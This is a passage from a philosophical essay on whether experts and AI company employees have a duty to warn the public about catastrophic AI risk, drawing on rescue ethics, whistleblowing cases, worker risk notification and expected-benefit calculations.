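Unlike the prisoners below the dam, voters can achieve things together that none of them could achieve alone. Some combinations of votes, letters, resignations and refusals would change how companies build AI.

But the existence of such a combination is not enough. A woman in front of a locked safe is able to press the numbers that would open it. But because she doesn't know them, she can't open the safe in the sense that matters for a duty. Millions of people who would all support a law, but who don't know about the danger or about one another, are in a similar position.

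A public warning can supply some of what they are missing. In the case of the swimmer whom thirty people could save by linking arms, each sunbather might at first be willing to join a chain but see no point in walking into rough water alone. Then someone shouts that they should link arms, and everyone hears it and can see that the others have heard it too. The shout is a large part of what makes the rescue possible, even though no single person who heard it could reach the swimmer.

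Philosophers disagree about who has a duty before the shout. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties* (2013), Stephanie Collins argues that a crowd of strangers is not organised enough to have duties. On her view, each person may instead have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act, and the group then has the duty to act. In *Joint Moral Duties* (2014), Anne Schwenkenbecher argues that people in an unorganised group can already hold a duty jointly, and that this joint duty is more than a collection of individual duties. Miller's view of several rescuers on one beach is closer to Schwenkenbecher's.

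Both accounts support warning others. On Collins's account, shouting is an obvious step towards forming a group that can act. On Schwenkenbecher's, it helps people do what they may already have a joint duty to do. Neither account makes the caller's duty depend on whether any one hearer could save the swimmer. Both are also compatible with Hindriks's limit on the duty to mobilise others, that the chance of persuading them must be good enough.

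That limit is much easier to meet on a beach than in national politics. The sunbathers all want the swimmer to live and will know within minutes whether the chain has worked. Voters disagree about whether there is a danger, and some companies spend money opposing rules. In April 2025, according to Fortune, Hinton said that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation, so "we have to have the public put pressure on governments to do something serious". He was making a claim about what would work, and did not say that a colleague who kept quiet would be failing in a duty.

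The 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Hinton also signed, gives the public a more formal role. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence to last at least until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports building it. People who have never heard about the danger cannot meaningfully give or refuse that support.

### Free choices along the way

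A critic may object that too many free choices separate the speaker from any rescue. Voters decide whether to care, legislators how to vote, and executives what to build. On this objection, their actions are attributable to them and not to the speaker, who has only talked.

Ambulance crews make free choices too. A driver could refuse to set out, but the caller has still done something she owed the patient. Callers rely on the driver because he will almost certainly come, even though he is free to refuse. If the objection is only that voters and executives are less predictable than ambulance drivers, it concerns how likely the help is and does not refute the first premise.

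The critic may instead be thinking about blame. If a whole country ignores a clear warning, the people who ignored it are at least partly to blame for what follows, and the speaker is not. That is right, but it doesn't help her decide whether to speak. A man who calls an ambulance has done his duty even if it never comes, and he could not excuse a failure to call by pointing out that it might not have come.

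More troublingly, people may freely respond in the wrong way. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has repeatedly warned that superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. Kennedy notes that investors bought the company's shares regardless. She quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky, who half-jokingly described a feeling that this may be the last chance to make money before something worse happens. Anthropic has committed about a trillion dollars to infrastructure, so money from investors who reason like this presumably helps pay for the development that Amodei warns about.

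A call for an ambulance rarely leads anyone to hurt the patient. But a warning about AI might lead some people to build faster and others to build more carefully, and a speaker who relies on indirect help has to count both groups. She can influence the balance by what she says. "This technology will be more powerful than anything in history" is more likely to attract investors than a description of a particular failure and a rule that would prevent it.

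### Recipients who may not act

Calling an ambulance is worthwhile because the service is willing and able to come. In *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption*, the philosopher Candice Delmas (2014) examines what happens to a similar duty when the recipient is less dependable. She starts with an argument that governments might give their citizens. On this argument, citizens have a duty to report crime and corruption because both undermine the peace and security that the state provides, and reports help the state respond.

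Delmas accepts this only under two conditions. The conduct must actually be wrong, not just something the state dislikes. The state must also be a dependable "disclosure recipient", meaning it has shown both the will and the power to hold wrongdoers to account. In southern Italy, the authorities arguably lacked the power to investigate the Mafia until at least the 1990s. In the segregated American South, officials had the power to prosecute white people who attacked Black people but lacked the will. Delmas holds that neither government could give its citizens a duty to report to it.

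The critic can use her conditions to argue that if Congress will not regulate AI and companies will not slow down, nobody has a duty to warn them, because the warning would be like a report to a sheriff who is the attacker's friend.

Delmas argues that when the state is undependable, people who know of serious government wrongdoing must tell the public, even if doing so is risky or illegal. The duty to the authorities comes first, and the duty to the public arises because the authorities fail. A defender of indirect help can argue similarly about AI that the less willing officials are to act on what experts tell them, the more reason experts have to address voters.

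The parallel is incomplete. Delmas discusses government wrongdoing and sets aside corporate corruption as such. She also has in mind someone who discloses information that others want to keep secret, whereas Hinton's warnings reveal no secrets and most of what AI companies do is legal. Her case for telling the public relies partly on the value of public awareness even when the wrong continues. That value may be a good reason to speak, but it cannot support a rescue duty, because the efficacy condition requires some prospect of a safer outcome.

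A rescue duty therefore requires that the public might act on the warning, and the critic can ask why anyone should expect more of the public than of Congress. Voters have the power to replace a legislature. Whether they would be willing to use it is less certain, but a warning may help make them willing, whereas an ambulance crew's willingness doesn't depend on the call. The speaker should consider how people would probably respond after hearing and discussing the danger, and their indifference beforehand is only weak evidence of that.

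This reply becomes weaker each time someone uses it. If several clear warnings have reached most of the population and had no effect, the next speaker has good evidence that hers will fail too. She would then need something new, such as further evidence, a more practical proposal or a different audience.

### Telling officials and researchers in private

The remaining objection is that a speaker could call the rescuers privately, as President Obama did over the Mosul Dam, without alarming the public.

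Hinton has tried private warnings as well as public ones. Shortly before an interview in October 2026, he attended a closed briefing for US senators. Huxiu reports that it left him slightly more hopeful, but that he thought the senators who chose to come were already more worried about AI than Congress as a whole. Any voluntary private briefing has this weakness, because it reaches people who are willing to listen, while passing a law may require the votes of those who stayed away. Some of them will take an interest only when their constituents do.

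Private warnings also add little when the recipients already know of the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as did Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives. A letter warning them that AI might cause human extinction would contain nothing new. If the companies have continued because they fear that a competitor will overtake them, they need a rule that binds their competitors too, and such a rule is politically possible only with public support.

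A public warning can also reach rescuers whom nobody has identified. The crew on the aeroplane address all the passengers because they don't know which one is a doctor. Similarly, a speaker can write privately to the head of a laboratory, but she doesn't know which student would choose a different subject if he knew about the problem, or which civil servant will be drafting the relevant rules in two years. Private letters also cannot create common knowledge. If a hundred legislators each receive one, they may all be worried without knowing that the others are too.

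Still, publicity is not right for every danger. Someone who discovers how to make an AI system design a pathogen should tell those who can fix the flaw and should not publish the method. The public can learn that the danger exists and how serious it is without learning how to cause it. Delmas makes a similar distinction about leaks, contrasting newspapers that published careful summaries of Edward Snowden's documents on American surveillance with WikiLeaks, which put hundreds of thousands of unedited military files online.

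A private warning is also not always safer than a public one for the person who gives it. Delmas cites a survey of whistleblowers in which more than 60 per cent of respondents had lost their jobs because of reprisals, and she notes that many employers punish people who raise concerns internally. A junior engineer who complains to her managers may risk nearly as much as she would by giving an interview to a newspaper, and the managers may find the complaint much easier to suppress.

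Whom to warn first depends on who can act and how quickly. If one executive can shut down a dangerous model this afternoon, the engineer who found the fault should call that executive. If he refuses, she can go to a regulator. How long she should wait for an answer before going to the press depends on how soon the harm might come. Hinton thinks there may be only a year or two left to prepare, so he would presumably not want her to wait long.

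## The view that the duty to warn does not depend on helping

Suppose the engineer who could telephone the prison below the failing dam had helped to build the dam, using concrete she knew was bad. Most people would think she owes the prisoners the truth in a way that a passing stranger does not, even if the call cannot get anyone out. Cases like this motivate the third position, that a speaker can owe people a warning because of what she has done to them, or because they have a claim to the information, whether or not the warning makes them safer.

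The clearest dispute about such a duty concerns whistleblowers, people who disclose wrongdoing by an organisation they work for.

### Whistleblowers who prevented nothing

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed five conditions for deciding when an employee should go public about a danger. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives them roughly as follows:

1. The organisation's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
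2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
3. She has tried the other internal procedures, or as many of them as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.
4. She has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable and impartial observer.
5. She has good grounds for thinking that going public will probably prevent the harm, and that the cost of doing so is reasonable.

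De George held that an employee may go public when the first three conditions are met, and must when all five are. The fifth is the likelihood reading of the efficacy condition. An employee who doubts that anyone will respond may still speak, but has no duty to under De George's criteria. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle?* (2024) connects this approach, which philosophers call the standard theory, with a general duty to prevent serious harm to others when doing so requires little sacrifice. On this view, whistleblowing is a kind of rescue that employees are well placed to carry out.

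In 1996 the philosopher Michael Davis argued that the standard theory fits badly with what we know about actual whistleblowers. They often suffer greatly for speaking out, so the burden is not small. Some expose deception or fraud that physically injures nobody, and many of the most admired prevented no harm. Davis accepted that the theory gives only sufficient conditions for a duty, so an employee who fails the fifth condition might have a duty for some other reason. But then the theory does not explain why the best-known whistleblowers ought to have spoken.

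His main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. On the night before the launch in January 1986, Boisjoly and his colleagues warned NASA by teleconference that the rubber O-rings in the rockets' joints might not seal in the cold. The launch would be more than 20 degrees Fahrenheit colder than any earlier one. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol asked for a break, during which a senior vice-president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his recommendation. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

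Chapman University's *The Whistle Blowers* (2013) cites this as a case in which whistleblowing was "tragically ineffective". But that night Boisjoly was arguing with his own managers and their customer through the usual channels, which is hardly whistleblowing. He went outside those channels later, when he testified to the presidential commission investigating the accident. Davis had this testimony in mind, and it came too late to save the astronauts. Boisjoly also suffered for testifying. He recalls in *Post-Disaster Treatment* that a senior manager had him kept away from NASA and in effect from the main work of redesigning the seals, although he could still be called the redesign coordinator.

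Davis argues instead that an employee must sometimes go public to avoid complicity. The duty applies only if what she would reveal comes from her work for an organisation she belongs to voluntarily. She must believe, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation is doing serious wrong. She must also believe that her work "will contribute … to the wrong" if she does not reveal what she knows (Davis, quoted in CIO Wiki). None of these conditions requires the disclosure to prevent harm. In Boisjoly's case, the wrong was a false record of the accident, which his work on the seals would have helped to support if he had kept quiet.

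This explains the case better than De George's fifth condition, at least if the harm is the explosion. But Boisjoly's testimony helped the commission find out what had gone wrong, and other astronauts were going to fly on the redesigned boosters. A defender of De George can say that Boisjoly had a duty to protect them. The example therefore shows that someone can have a duty to speak when it is too late to prevent one disaster, but it is much weaker evidence for a duty to speak when speaking will help nobody.

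Complicity also gives a weak reason to speak in the cases that matter most here. Suppose an engineer's code already runs inside a dangerous AI model. The code will keep running whether or not she talks to a newspaper, so it is hard to see how talking makes her less complicit. She can stop adding to the danger by resigning, but she can do that without telling anyone about the danger. Davis's theory does not cover her after she leaves, because he thinks that only current insiders can blow the whistle. If a journalist calls her after that, she needs some other reason to answer.

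Staying silent might itself make the engineer complicit. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (Philosophical Studies) defends a "deliberative" account of complicity, based on what people owe one another when they reason about what to do. On this account, a person who stays silent about harassment can be complicit in it. This kind of duty seems to hold even when speaking up won't help, since a man ought to object to a colleague's harassment even if the colleague will take no notice. But it most obviously requires him to speak to the colleague, so it gives the engineer a better reason to confront her managers than to warn the public.

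### Putting a wrong right

A duty to make amends does cover people who have left. *Obligatory whistleblowing* (Boot, 2019) bases a civil servant's obligation to disclose government wrongdoing on complicity. Boot argues that someone who has helped to do wrong must help to put it right, and that disclosure may be the most effective way to do so. A person who ignores this obligation deserves blame, in Boot's view, although weightier considerations can override it. The disclosure must also serve the public interest, do as little harm as possible and be a last resort.

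The engineer who resigned on Friday still has whatever obligation she acquired while she worked there. She may also have to accept a heavier burden than a stranger would. The prospect of ruining an expensive suit might excuse a passer-by from helping a swimmer, but it does not excuse the man who pushed the swimmer off the pier.

However, putting something right means achieving a result. If disclosure would remedy nothing, she has to look for something else that would. This brings back a more lenient version of the efficacy condition, since people can make amends without preventing harm. They can admit what they did, compensate the victims or correct the record, as Boisjoly did. But these remedies only work if someone is alive to receive them, and human extinction would leave no one. Anyone who has helped create that danger therefore has to make amends beforehand, and the obvious way is to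 help prevent it.

### What researchers owed the workers they had studied

The claim that people have a right to know about a danger, even if they can do nothing about it, was tested for a long time in the United States. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, used old records to find out whether workers exposed to particular substances had died more often of certain diseases. When it found a higher risk, it generally published the result in the scientific literature. It did not write to the surviving workers, many of whom did not know they were in danger.

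Nobody could undo the exposure by then. An early diagnosis would help some workers, because surgeons can often treat bladder cancer when it is found early. Others faced diseases such as black lung, for which doctors could offer comfort but not a longer life. NIOSH's *The Right to Know* (1977), a report for the US Senate, accepted that exposed workers had a right to be told, but doubted that telling them would help by itself and warned that it could do harm without counselling and medical care.

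In late 1981 J. Donald Millar, the agency's new director, asked two groups of advisers whether it should notify workers individually. He later recalled in a talk, *The Right to Know in the Workplace*, that their answers were "180 degrees apart". The lawyers found no legal duty to notify workers and warned that doing so could expose the agency to lawsuits. The ethics committee of the agency's parent body, the Centers for Disease Control, found a moral duty to notify them. *High-Risk Worker Notification* (Needleman 1990), a review of the debate, reports that the committee knew some workers were beyond medical help and that the news might hurt others. The committee still concluded in 1983 that the agency should aim to increase people's knowledge "even if the individual may potentially suffer from it".

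Schulte (1985), an epidemiologist at the agency, likewise concluded in *The epidemiologic basis for the notification of subjects of cohort studies* that people have a fundamental right to know the results of studies about them, "regardless of whether there are intervention possibilities". This is a direct rejection of the efficacy condition, though it concerns a right to information, not a duty to rescue.

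The politicians were less willing to set the benefits aside. A bill to create a national system of notification passed the House of Representatives in October 1987, but opponents in the Senate filibustered it, objecting among other things that notified workers would gain no medical benefit. Ringen, in *The Case for Worker Notification*, called it a "utilitarian error" to treat medical benefit as the essential justification, and appealed to self-determination. But Ringen also argued at some length that the benefits were real. For example, even workers with asbestos in their lungs could avoid dying of some infections. Bayer (1986), in *Notifying workers at risk*, observed that both sides argued about clinical consequences, although the dispute was also about which powerful interests should bear the burden of uncertainty.

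Millar's answer lies between the committee's and the lawyers'. He thought that a right to know depends on its consequences, and noted that Americans already treat the right to life this way when they accept war. But he put the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold the information. They need a compelling reason, which would probably have to be that telling workers would lead to more deaths than not telling them. Millar thought such a case very unlikely.

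Under Millar's rule, a warning is owed even if it neither prevents nor causes any deaths. Fear would not normally justify silence either, so the rule conflicts with much of the first position, even though Millar calls himself a consequentialist. His war analogy supports his theory less well than he thought. It shows that something important enough can override a right, but someone who thinks the right exists regardless of its benefits can accept that too.

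NIOSH began notifying the subjects of its studies in 1988, according to Boal, Friedland and Schulte (1995), in *Workers' response to risk notification*.

### How the workers took it

Several research teams checked whether notification had caused lasting distress. In Augusta, Georgia, a chemical company had exposed workers to a dye ingredient that raised their risk of bladder cancer about fourfold. Psychologists tested 140 of them one month and seven months after screening, and found no sign that notification and screening had caused serious psychological problems. At a plant in Port Allegany, Pennsylvania, where the danger was asbestos, researchers telephoned 133 people in the notification programme several years after it began. Their stress levels did not differ from those of 137 workers who had never been exposed. About 90 per cent of the workers wanted to be told about such risks.

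The results were similar in Cloquet, Minnesota, another asbestos case. Most workers said they had worried when they first heard of the danger, but mainly about their future health, and those who worried more were more likely to attend the medical screening. The delay in getting screened may have been worse than the news. Nearly 180 people asked their union for screening after hearing about the danger from local media, then waited more than a year while the company resisted handing over lists of names.

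The Port Allegany study is the most relevant to an inescapable danger, because Ringen rates the prospects for medical treatment there as poor. But those workers still had examinations, counselling and advice about smoking, which greatly increases the danger from asbestos. The Cloquet workers had a strong union and free screening. None of these studies shows how people would react to a letter that offered them nothing. New Jersey's health department came closer to sending such a letter when it wrote to about 200 foundry and ceramics workers whom it had screened for silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling dust. It sent their results, some leaflets and a telephone number. Nobody rang, so the department never learned how the news had affected them.

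Other people's reactions sometimes did more damage than the news itself. At a vinyl chloride plant in Louisville, Kentucky, the company moved workers with signs of health damage to a separate building that their colleagues called "skid row". Some of these workers' early test results later turned out to be wrong. In Augusta, a researcher found that some men had stopped having sex with their wives because they thought cancer was contagious. Everyone faces the same danger from AI, so a warning would not single anyone out and is unlikely to cause this kind of stigma, but people could still misunderstand it.

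### People who would rather not know

Not everyone who has a right to know wants to know. Huntington's disease is an inherited disorder that progressively damages movement, thought and mood, and each child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it. A blood test can show whether a healthy adult carries the mutation. But *Huntington's disease*, a 2024 guide for doctors, reports that fewer than 20 per cent of people at risk ask for the test, mainly because no treatment could change the course of the disease.

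Most people turn down the information when they cannot use it to protect themselves, which looks like good evidence for the first position, but they have other reasons too. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* lists fear of a bad result and worry about the effect on their children. The result can also cause practical problems. British insurers, for instance, may ask for it when somebody wants more than £500,000 of cover.

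The minority who take the test mostly want to end the uncertainty and plan their lives. *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington’s Disease and Incentives to Improve Care* describes an earlier study of people who had learned they carried the mutation. More than half chose to have children using genetic testing of the embryo or foetus, and 35 per cent decided to have no more children. So the result did help some of them protect a child who might otherwise have inherited the disease.

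The same article reports that people feel significant distress while deciding whether to take the test. Not knowing can also be hard, and *Maintaining psychological well‐being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* notes that researchers have largely ignored how untested people fare. We therefore cannot assume that those who decline the test are at peace and that a result would disturb them.

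Clinics respond to all this by letting people choose. *1993–2014* (Mandich, Lamp and colleagues, 2017) counted 299 applicants over two decades at the University of Genoa, where people who wanted the test went through a counselling programme involving a geneticist, a psychologist and a neurologist. In Britain the process usually takes several consultations. The right to know is a right to get the answer on request, and nobody contacts a healthy stranger to tell her that she has the mutation.

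Applied to AI, this supports a duty to make information available and to answer questions truthfully. A company could satisfy it by publishing what it knows about the danger in a form people can find and understand. It would not have to advertise the danger to a mass audience. But the clinic's approach has limits even in genetics, because one person's positive result can reveal something about relatives who chose not to be tested. Information about a danger to everybody unavoidably reveals something about people who chose not to learn of it.

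A person whose parent has Huntington's generally knows that there is a question to ask. Most of the notified workers did not, which is why the ethics committee wanted the agency to write first. Many people have now heard that some experts fear AI, and in that respect the public is like the families. But when a company's own tests reveal something that nobody outside has reason to suspect, the public is more like the workers.

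### Consent and the chance to object

The Challenger astronauts did not know about the problem with the O-rings. If someone had told them, they might have refused to board, in which case the warning would have been an ordinary rescue. But they also seem to have had separate grounds for complaint, because other people had taken a serious risk with their lives without asking them.

Millar describes a strict version of this idea: no worker should face any risk without informed consent, whatever the consequences. He regards it as an obstacle to workable policy. A more moderate version is that someone who imposes a serious risk on others must tell them and give them a chance to object. Many people probably have this version in mind when they say in public debates about AI that nobody asked them.

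Disclosure alone cannot meet this demand. A prisoner who is told that his cell will flood has not consented to the flood. If people cannot refuse a risk, the company that creates it still lacks their consent after telling them about it. Consent then requires the company not to impose the risk at all. The argument therefore supports the claim that a company must not build a dangerous system much more strongly than the claim that it must announce one.

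A warning can also give people a chance to object, which can be worth something even if they won't get their way. They can lodge a complaint, refuse to work on the project, tell the people responsible what they think of them, or perhaps go to court. After the notification in Augusta, workers brought 171 lawsuits. The company settled 120 for an estimated total of $500,000, but courts rejected the other 51 because the time limit had passed. Earlier notice could have given those workers a claim, even if it had done nothing for their health.

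Objections like these still depend on somebody hearing them. In the discussion after his talk, Millar agreed that rights can be "hollow". He cited the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, who thought that a right to know means little at work without other rights, such as the right to complain to the safety regulator and to accompany its inspectors. Their point is a reason not to separate knowledge from action too sharply. But if workers lack those other rights, that is a reason to grant them, and an employer who has made complaints useless can hardly use that fact to justify keeping workers ignorant.

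The duty to inform also seems to persist when people fail to use the information. Since the 1980s, US regulations have required employers to label dangerous chemicals and train workers to handle them. *Worker "Right to Know" in 30-Year Retrospect* (2007) found it "debatable" whether workers had protected themselves better as a result. Hardly anyone would conclude that employers may stop telling workers which chemicals they are handling.

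Citizens may have a similar claim to know what their governments do. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, argues that leaking state secrets can be justified if the leaker acts with restraint and exposes something the public ought to know and deliberate about. Deliberation can be worthwhile even if the government then carries on as before. But Delmas is defending a permission to disclose secrets, which is much weaker than a duty to disclose them.

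### A different duty from rescue

Someone who believes that rescue has to help can accept almost everything in this debate. Suppose a man owes £100 to a swimmer who is now drowning out of reach. He still owes the money, but his debt has no bearing on when people must attempt a rescue. In the same way, a company's duty to be honest with the people it endangers is separate from any duty to rescue them, so it does not show that a rescue duty can require a useless warning.

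This reply is correct, and anyone who makes it also concedes that a person can do wrong by keeping quiet when a warning would save nobody. Most people who appeal to complicity or the right to know wanted to establish that. The remaining question is who has these other duties, since they apply to far fewer people than a rescue duty would.

The duty to warn clearly binds a company that creates the danger. The company imposes the risk, profits from doing so, and often knows things about its own systems that nobody else does. It therefore owes the public the facts even if it expects no response, and it cannot excuse itself by saying that disclosure would hurt its share price. But disclosure does not discharge its other duties. A man who tells his friend that robbing a bank is wrong and then drives him there is still complicit, because by driving he treats the robbery as acceptable. A company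 that warns the world about its next model while continuing to build it is in much the same position.

Its employees have weaker versions of the same duties, depending on what they contribute and what they know. An engineer who has seen a dangerous test result that her managers are hiding has much more to make amends for and to reveal than a cook in the company canteen, who has little to make amends for and probably nothing to reveal. It is harder to say what a scientist such as Hinton owes. His early research helped make today's systems possible, but Boot's obligation arises from wrongdoing, and it was not wrong to study neural networks in the 1980s.

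An outsider who only knows about the danger has no wrong to make amends for and doesn't need anyone's consent. NIOSH had not exposed anyone to asbestos or dye chemicals either, and the ethics committee still thought it had a duty to tell the workers. But NIOSH had a closer connection to the workers than such an outsider would. It was a public agency with a general responsibility for informing workers about hazards, it had used these workers' records, and it had results about them that they could not easily have found for themselves. A government institute that tests unreleased AI models would be in a similar position, and so might an academic if a company had shown them its confidential results.

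Most people who might warn about AI have no secret to disclose and no special relationship with the public. A philosophy lecturer who is convinced by the published arguments, for example, has a duty of honesty not to lie if her students ask what she thinks, but she can meet it without ever raising the subject. If she also has a duty to go on television and warn people, it must be a duty of rescue, so it matters whether her warning would help.

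## How likely and how large the help must be

The philosophy lecturer who is thinking of going on television cannot know whether her warning would help. She can only estimate the chance that it would, which will be small. Nearly everyone who accepts the efficacy condition agrees that an act must have some chance of helping but need not be certain to help. One way to decide how high the chance must be is to set a minimum probability and excuse anyone whose act falls below it. Another is to multiply the probability of success by the size of the benefit, which gives the expected benefit, and weigh that against the burden on the speaker. These tests often give different results for AI warnings, because one speech is very unlikely to prevent a catastrophe but the benefit would be enormous if it did.

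### A minimum chance of success

Doctors have long argued about when a treatment is so unlikely to work that they need not offer it. In 1990 Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed that doctors call a treatment futile if it had failed in the last 100 cases. A treatment that works for 3 per cent of patients would fail 100 times in a row only about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048). The rule therefore lets doctors stop offering a treatment once they can be fairly confident that its success rate is below 3 per cent.

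The three accepted that other people might prefer longer or shorter odds. They argued for some limit because of the patients whom the treatment fails. Trying to restart a dying patient's heart can break ribs, and if it works once in 100 attempts, 99 people go through it for nothing. CEJA (1996), the ethics council of the American Medical Association, acknowledged in *Medical Futility in End-of-Life Care* that the meaning of futility "inherently involves a value judgment".

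This makes it hard to apply the 3 per cent figure to rescue. Throwing a rope to a drowning man hurts nobody, and a bystander who didn't throw one because it had only a 2 per cent chance of reaching him would have behaved badly. The harm done by a warning is somewhere between that of throwing the rope and that of the broken ribs, since a warning may frighten millions of people but rarely injures them. The minimum chance of success ought to be lower when trying does less harm. But if the minimum depends on the harm, it is hard to see why it should not also depend on the size of the benefit.

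There is a practical difficulty too. A hospital can count 100 resuscitations, but nobody has records of 100 similar AI warnings with known results.

The medical debate does show that an effect is not always a benefit. Doctors used to prescribe the hormone erythropoietin to raise some anaemic patients' blood counts to normal, and later found that this caused more strokes, heart attacks and deaths. Similarly, a warning that fills a square with protesters has an effect, but it helps only if the danger falls.

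Philosophers have considered a stricter requirement for self-defence, the success condition, which Daniel Statman discussed in 2008. Under this condition, an otherwise wrongful act is justified self-defence only if it stops the attack. Someone who fights back and fails is usually excused but not justified. Statman noticed that this would require victims who expect to lose to surrender. His solution was that a hopeless defence can still succeed in protecting the victim's honour, even if it cannot protect her body or her life.

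Honour might also justify a hopeless warning, since people facing extinction may keep some dignity by refusing to accept it quietly, but it would not make the warning a duty. It explains only why a victim may fight back, and a rescue duty concerns what people must do. The success condition also limits when one person may hurt another, whereas someone who gives a warning attacks nobody and has less to justify.

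Other writers on self-defence require less than success. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, quotes the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, who thinks defenders must at least believe that their force can fend off the threat "to some extent". *The Limits of Self-Defense* rejects a fixed minimum and looks for the best trade-off between the chance of success, the completeness of the defence and the harm it would probably do. On this approach, a 5 per cent chance of success might justify a shove but not a bomb. The same reasoning favours judging warnings by their expected benefit.

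### One warning, five steps

Suppose a senior engineer resigns from an AI company and publicly calls for a law requiring companies to have a licence to build the most powerful models. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The warning reaches most voters | 50% | 50% |
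| Enough of them believe it | 20% | 10% |
| Enough of those who believe it press their representatives | 30% | 3% |
| The legislature passes a law it would otherwise have rejected | 10% | 0.3% |
| The law works | 40% | 0.12% |

Suppose also that a working law would reduce the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. With about 8 billion people alive, that reduction would save 80 million lives on average. The engineer has a 0.12 per cent chance of bringing it about, so the expected benefit of her warning is 96,000 lives.

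If she has a duty to warn only when the warning in fact saves people, the chance that she has that duty is about 12 in a million, and nobody will ever know whether she had it. If the duty requires at least a 3 per cent chance of helping, she is excused, because her chance of producing a working law is only a twenty-fifth of that. She would just reach the minimum if political pressure by itself counted as help, but pressure is an effect and not yet a benefit. If the test is expected benefit, she must speak, because saving an expected 96,000 lives easily outweighs losing a salary.

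Suppose that the leaders of the legislature have promised to block every AI bill, and the chance of passing the law falls from 10 per cent to one in 10,000. Her overall chance drops to about one in 800,000. She is even more clearly excused under the 3 per cent minimum, but the expected benefit is still 96 lives, and many people would think that worth losing a job for. The expected benefit would disappear only if the chance of passing the law were exactly zero.

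When one step is this unlikely, improving the others hardly helps, because even if they were all certain, she would still have only one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. But the obstacle affects only help that comes through the legislature. Suppose her warning also has one chance in 1,000 of persuading a large company to adopt safeguards that would achieve a tenth as much as the law. That would save 8,000 lives on average, so she should direct most of her effort at the company.

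She should not put much trust in the totals. If each of her five original estimates is twice as high as it should be, the true product is 32 times smaller and the expected benefit is 3,000 lives. If each is half as high as it should be, the expected benefit is about 3 million. She has to speak in either case. The risk of making things worse, for example by prompting rivals to build faster, could reverse that verdict. If the warning has a 0.2 per cent chance of raising the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, the expected result is a net loss of 64,000 lives. Her duty then depends on whether the chance of helping (0.12 per cent) is smaller than the chance of harming (0.2 per cent), and nobody can measure either of them well.

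### Tiny chances of vast benefits

The case with the hostile legislature leads to a familiar objection. If every probability counts, however small, and the benefit can be the survival of humanity, then almost any act becomes obligatory. Suppose a postcard to a randomly chosen official has one chance in a billion of saving everyone alive. Its expected benefit is eight lives, which is more than most people could otherwise save in the five minutes it takes to write. By this reasoning, everyone ought to spend every evening writing postcards.

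Counting future people makes the problem worse. If survival would allow another ten thousand trillion people to live, a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing it is worth 10,000 lives. Someone who thinks no rescue duty requires an AI warning can reasonably reply that we cannot use a test with such results to determine what we owe one another.

Ignoring any probability below, say, one in a million creates two problems, even though people already ignore very small risks when they cross a quiet road. Suppose each of 1,000 engineers has one chance in 2 million of bringing about a safer law. Each of them could keep quiet under this rule, although together they have roughly one chance in 2,000. The result also depends on how an engineer describes her plan, since a single interview may fall below the limit when a year of interviews would not.

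Because the burden must be reasonable, nobody has to spend her whole life writing postcards. But this doesn't excuse her from writing the first one, which takes almost no effort. Miller judges whether a burden is reasonable by comparing it with the harm to the victim, which gives her little protection when the harm is everybody's death. A limit on how much a person must sacrifice over her lifetime would protect her better.

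A more convincing reply is that the person writing the postcard has no evidence for the figure of one in a billion. The postcard could also irritate the official into opposing a good law, and the writer has no reason to think this less likely. But if a committee has asked for testimony on a particular bill, and the engineer has seen test results that its members have not, she has some reason to believe that her warning is more likely to help than to harm.

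The expected-benefit test should therefore apply only when the speaker has evidence of this kind. Hindriks's condition that a person must have adequate reason to believe her contribution would help supports the same restriction. The restriction does not fully answer the objection, since someone with excellent evidence for a one-in-a-billion chance would still face an extreme demand. But it is hard to imagine what such evidence would look like in politics.

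### A hundred warnings and an unknown number

So far, the engineer has been the only person giving a warning. If others are giving warnings too, she needs to know the chance that hers makes a counterfactual difference, meaning that the outcome is better than it would have been if she alone had kept quiet.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) considers a similar problem about buying chicken. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but a customer has one chance in 25 of causing an order for 25 more chickens. On average, buying one chicken therefore leads to the suffering of one more. Kagan thinks the exact number doesn't matter, because if an order follows every T purchases, the customer has one chance in T of affecting T chickens.

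Kagan points out that if exactly 25 people buy chickens, all 25 make a difference, not just the 25th, because the butcher would not have ordered the crate if any one of them had stayed away. If 67 people buy chickens, none of them makes a difference, not even the 50th, because the butcher would still have ordered two crates with one customer fewer.

Warnings could work by reaching a threshold. Suppose 100 experts speak out, and the legislature will pass a working law if the number of warnings reaches an unknown figure, equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. Together the experts have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. One expert's warning makes a difference only if the figure is exactly 100, because the other 99 warnings would be enough for any lower figure and all 100 would fall short of any higher one. Her chance of making the difference is therefore one in 1,000. If the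 law would save 80 million lives on average, her warning saves 80,000 on average. The 100 warnings together save 8 million on average, so her share is exactly one hundredth of the total.

Kagan allows an exception for people with special information. He imagines a customer getting a call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who can prove that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. She then knows that her purchase will have no effect.

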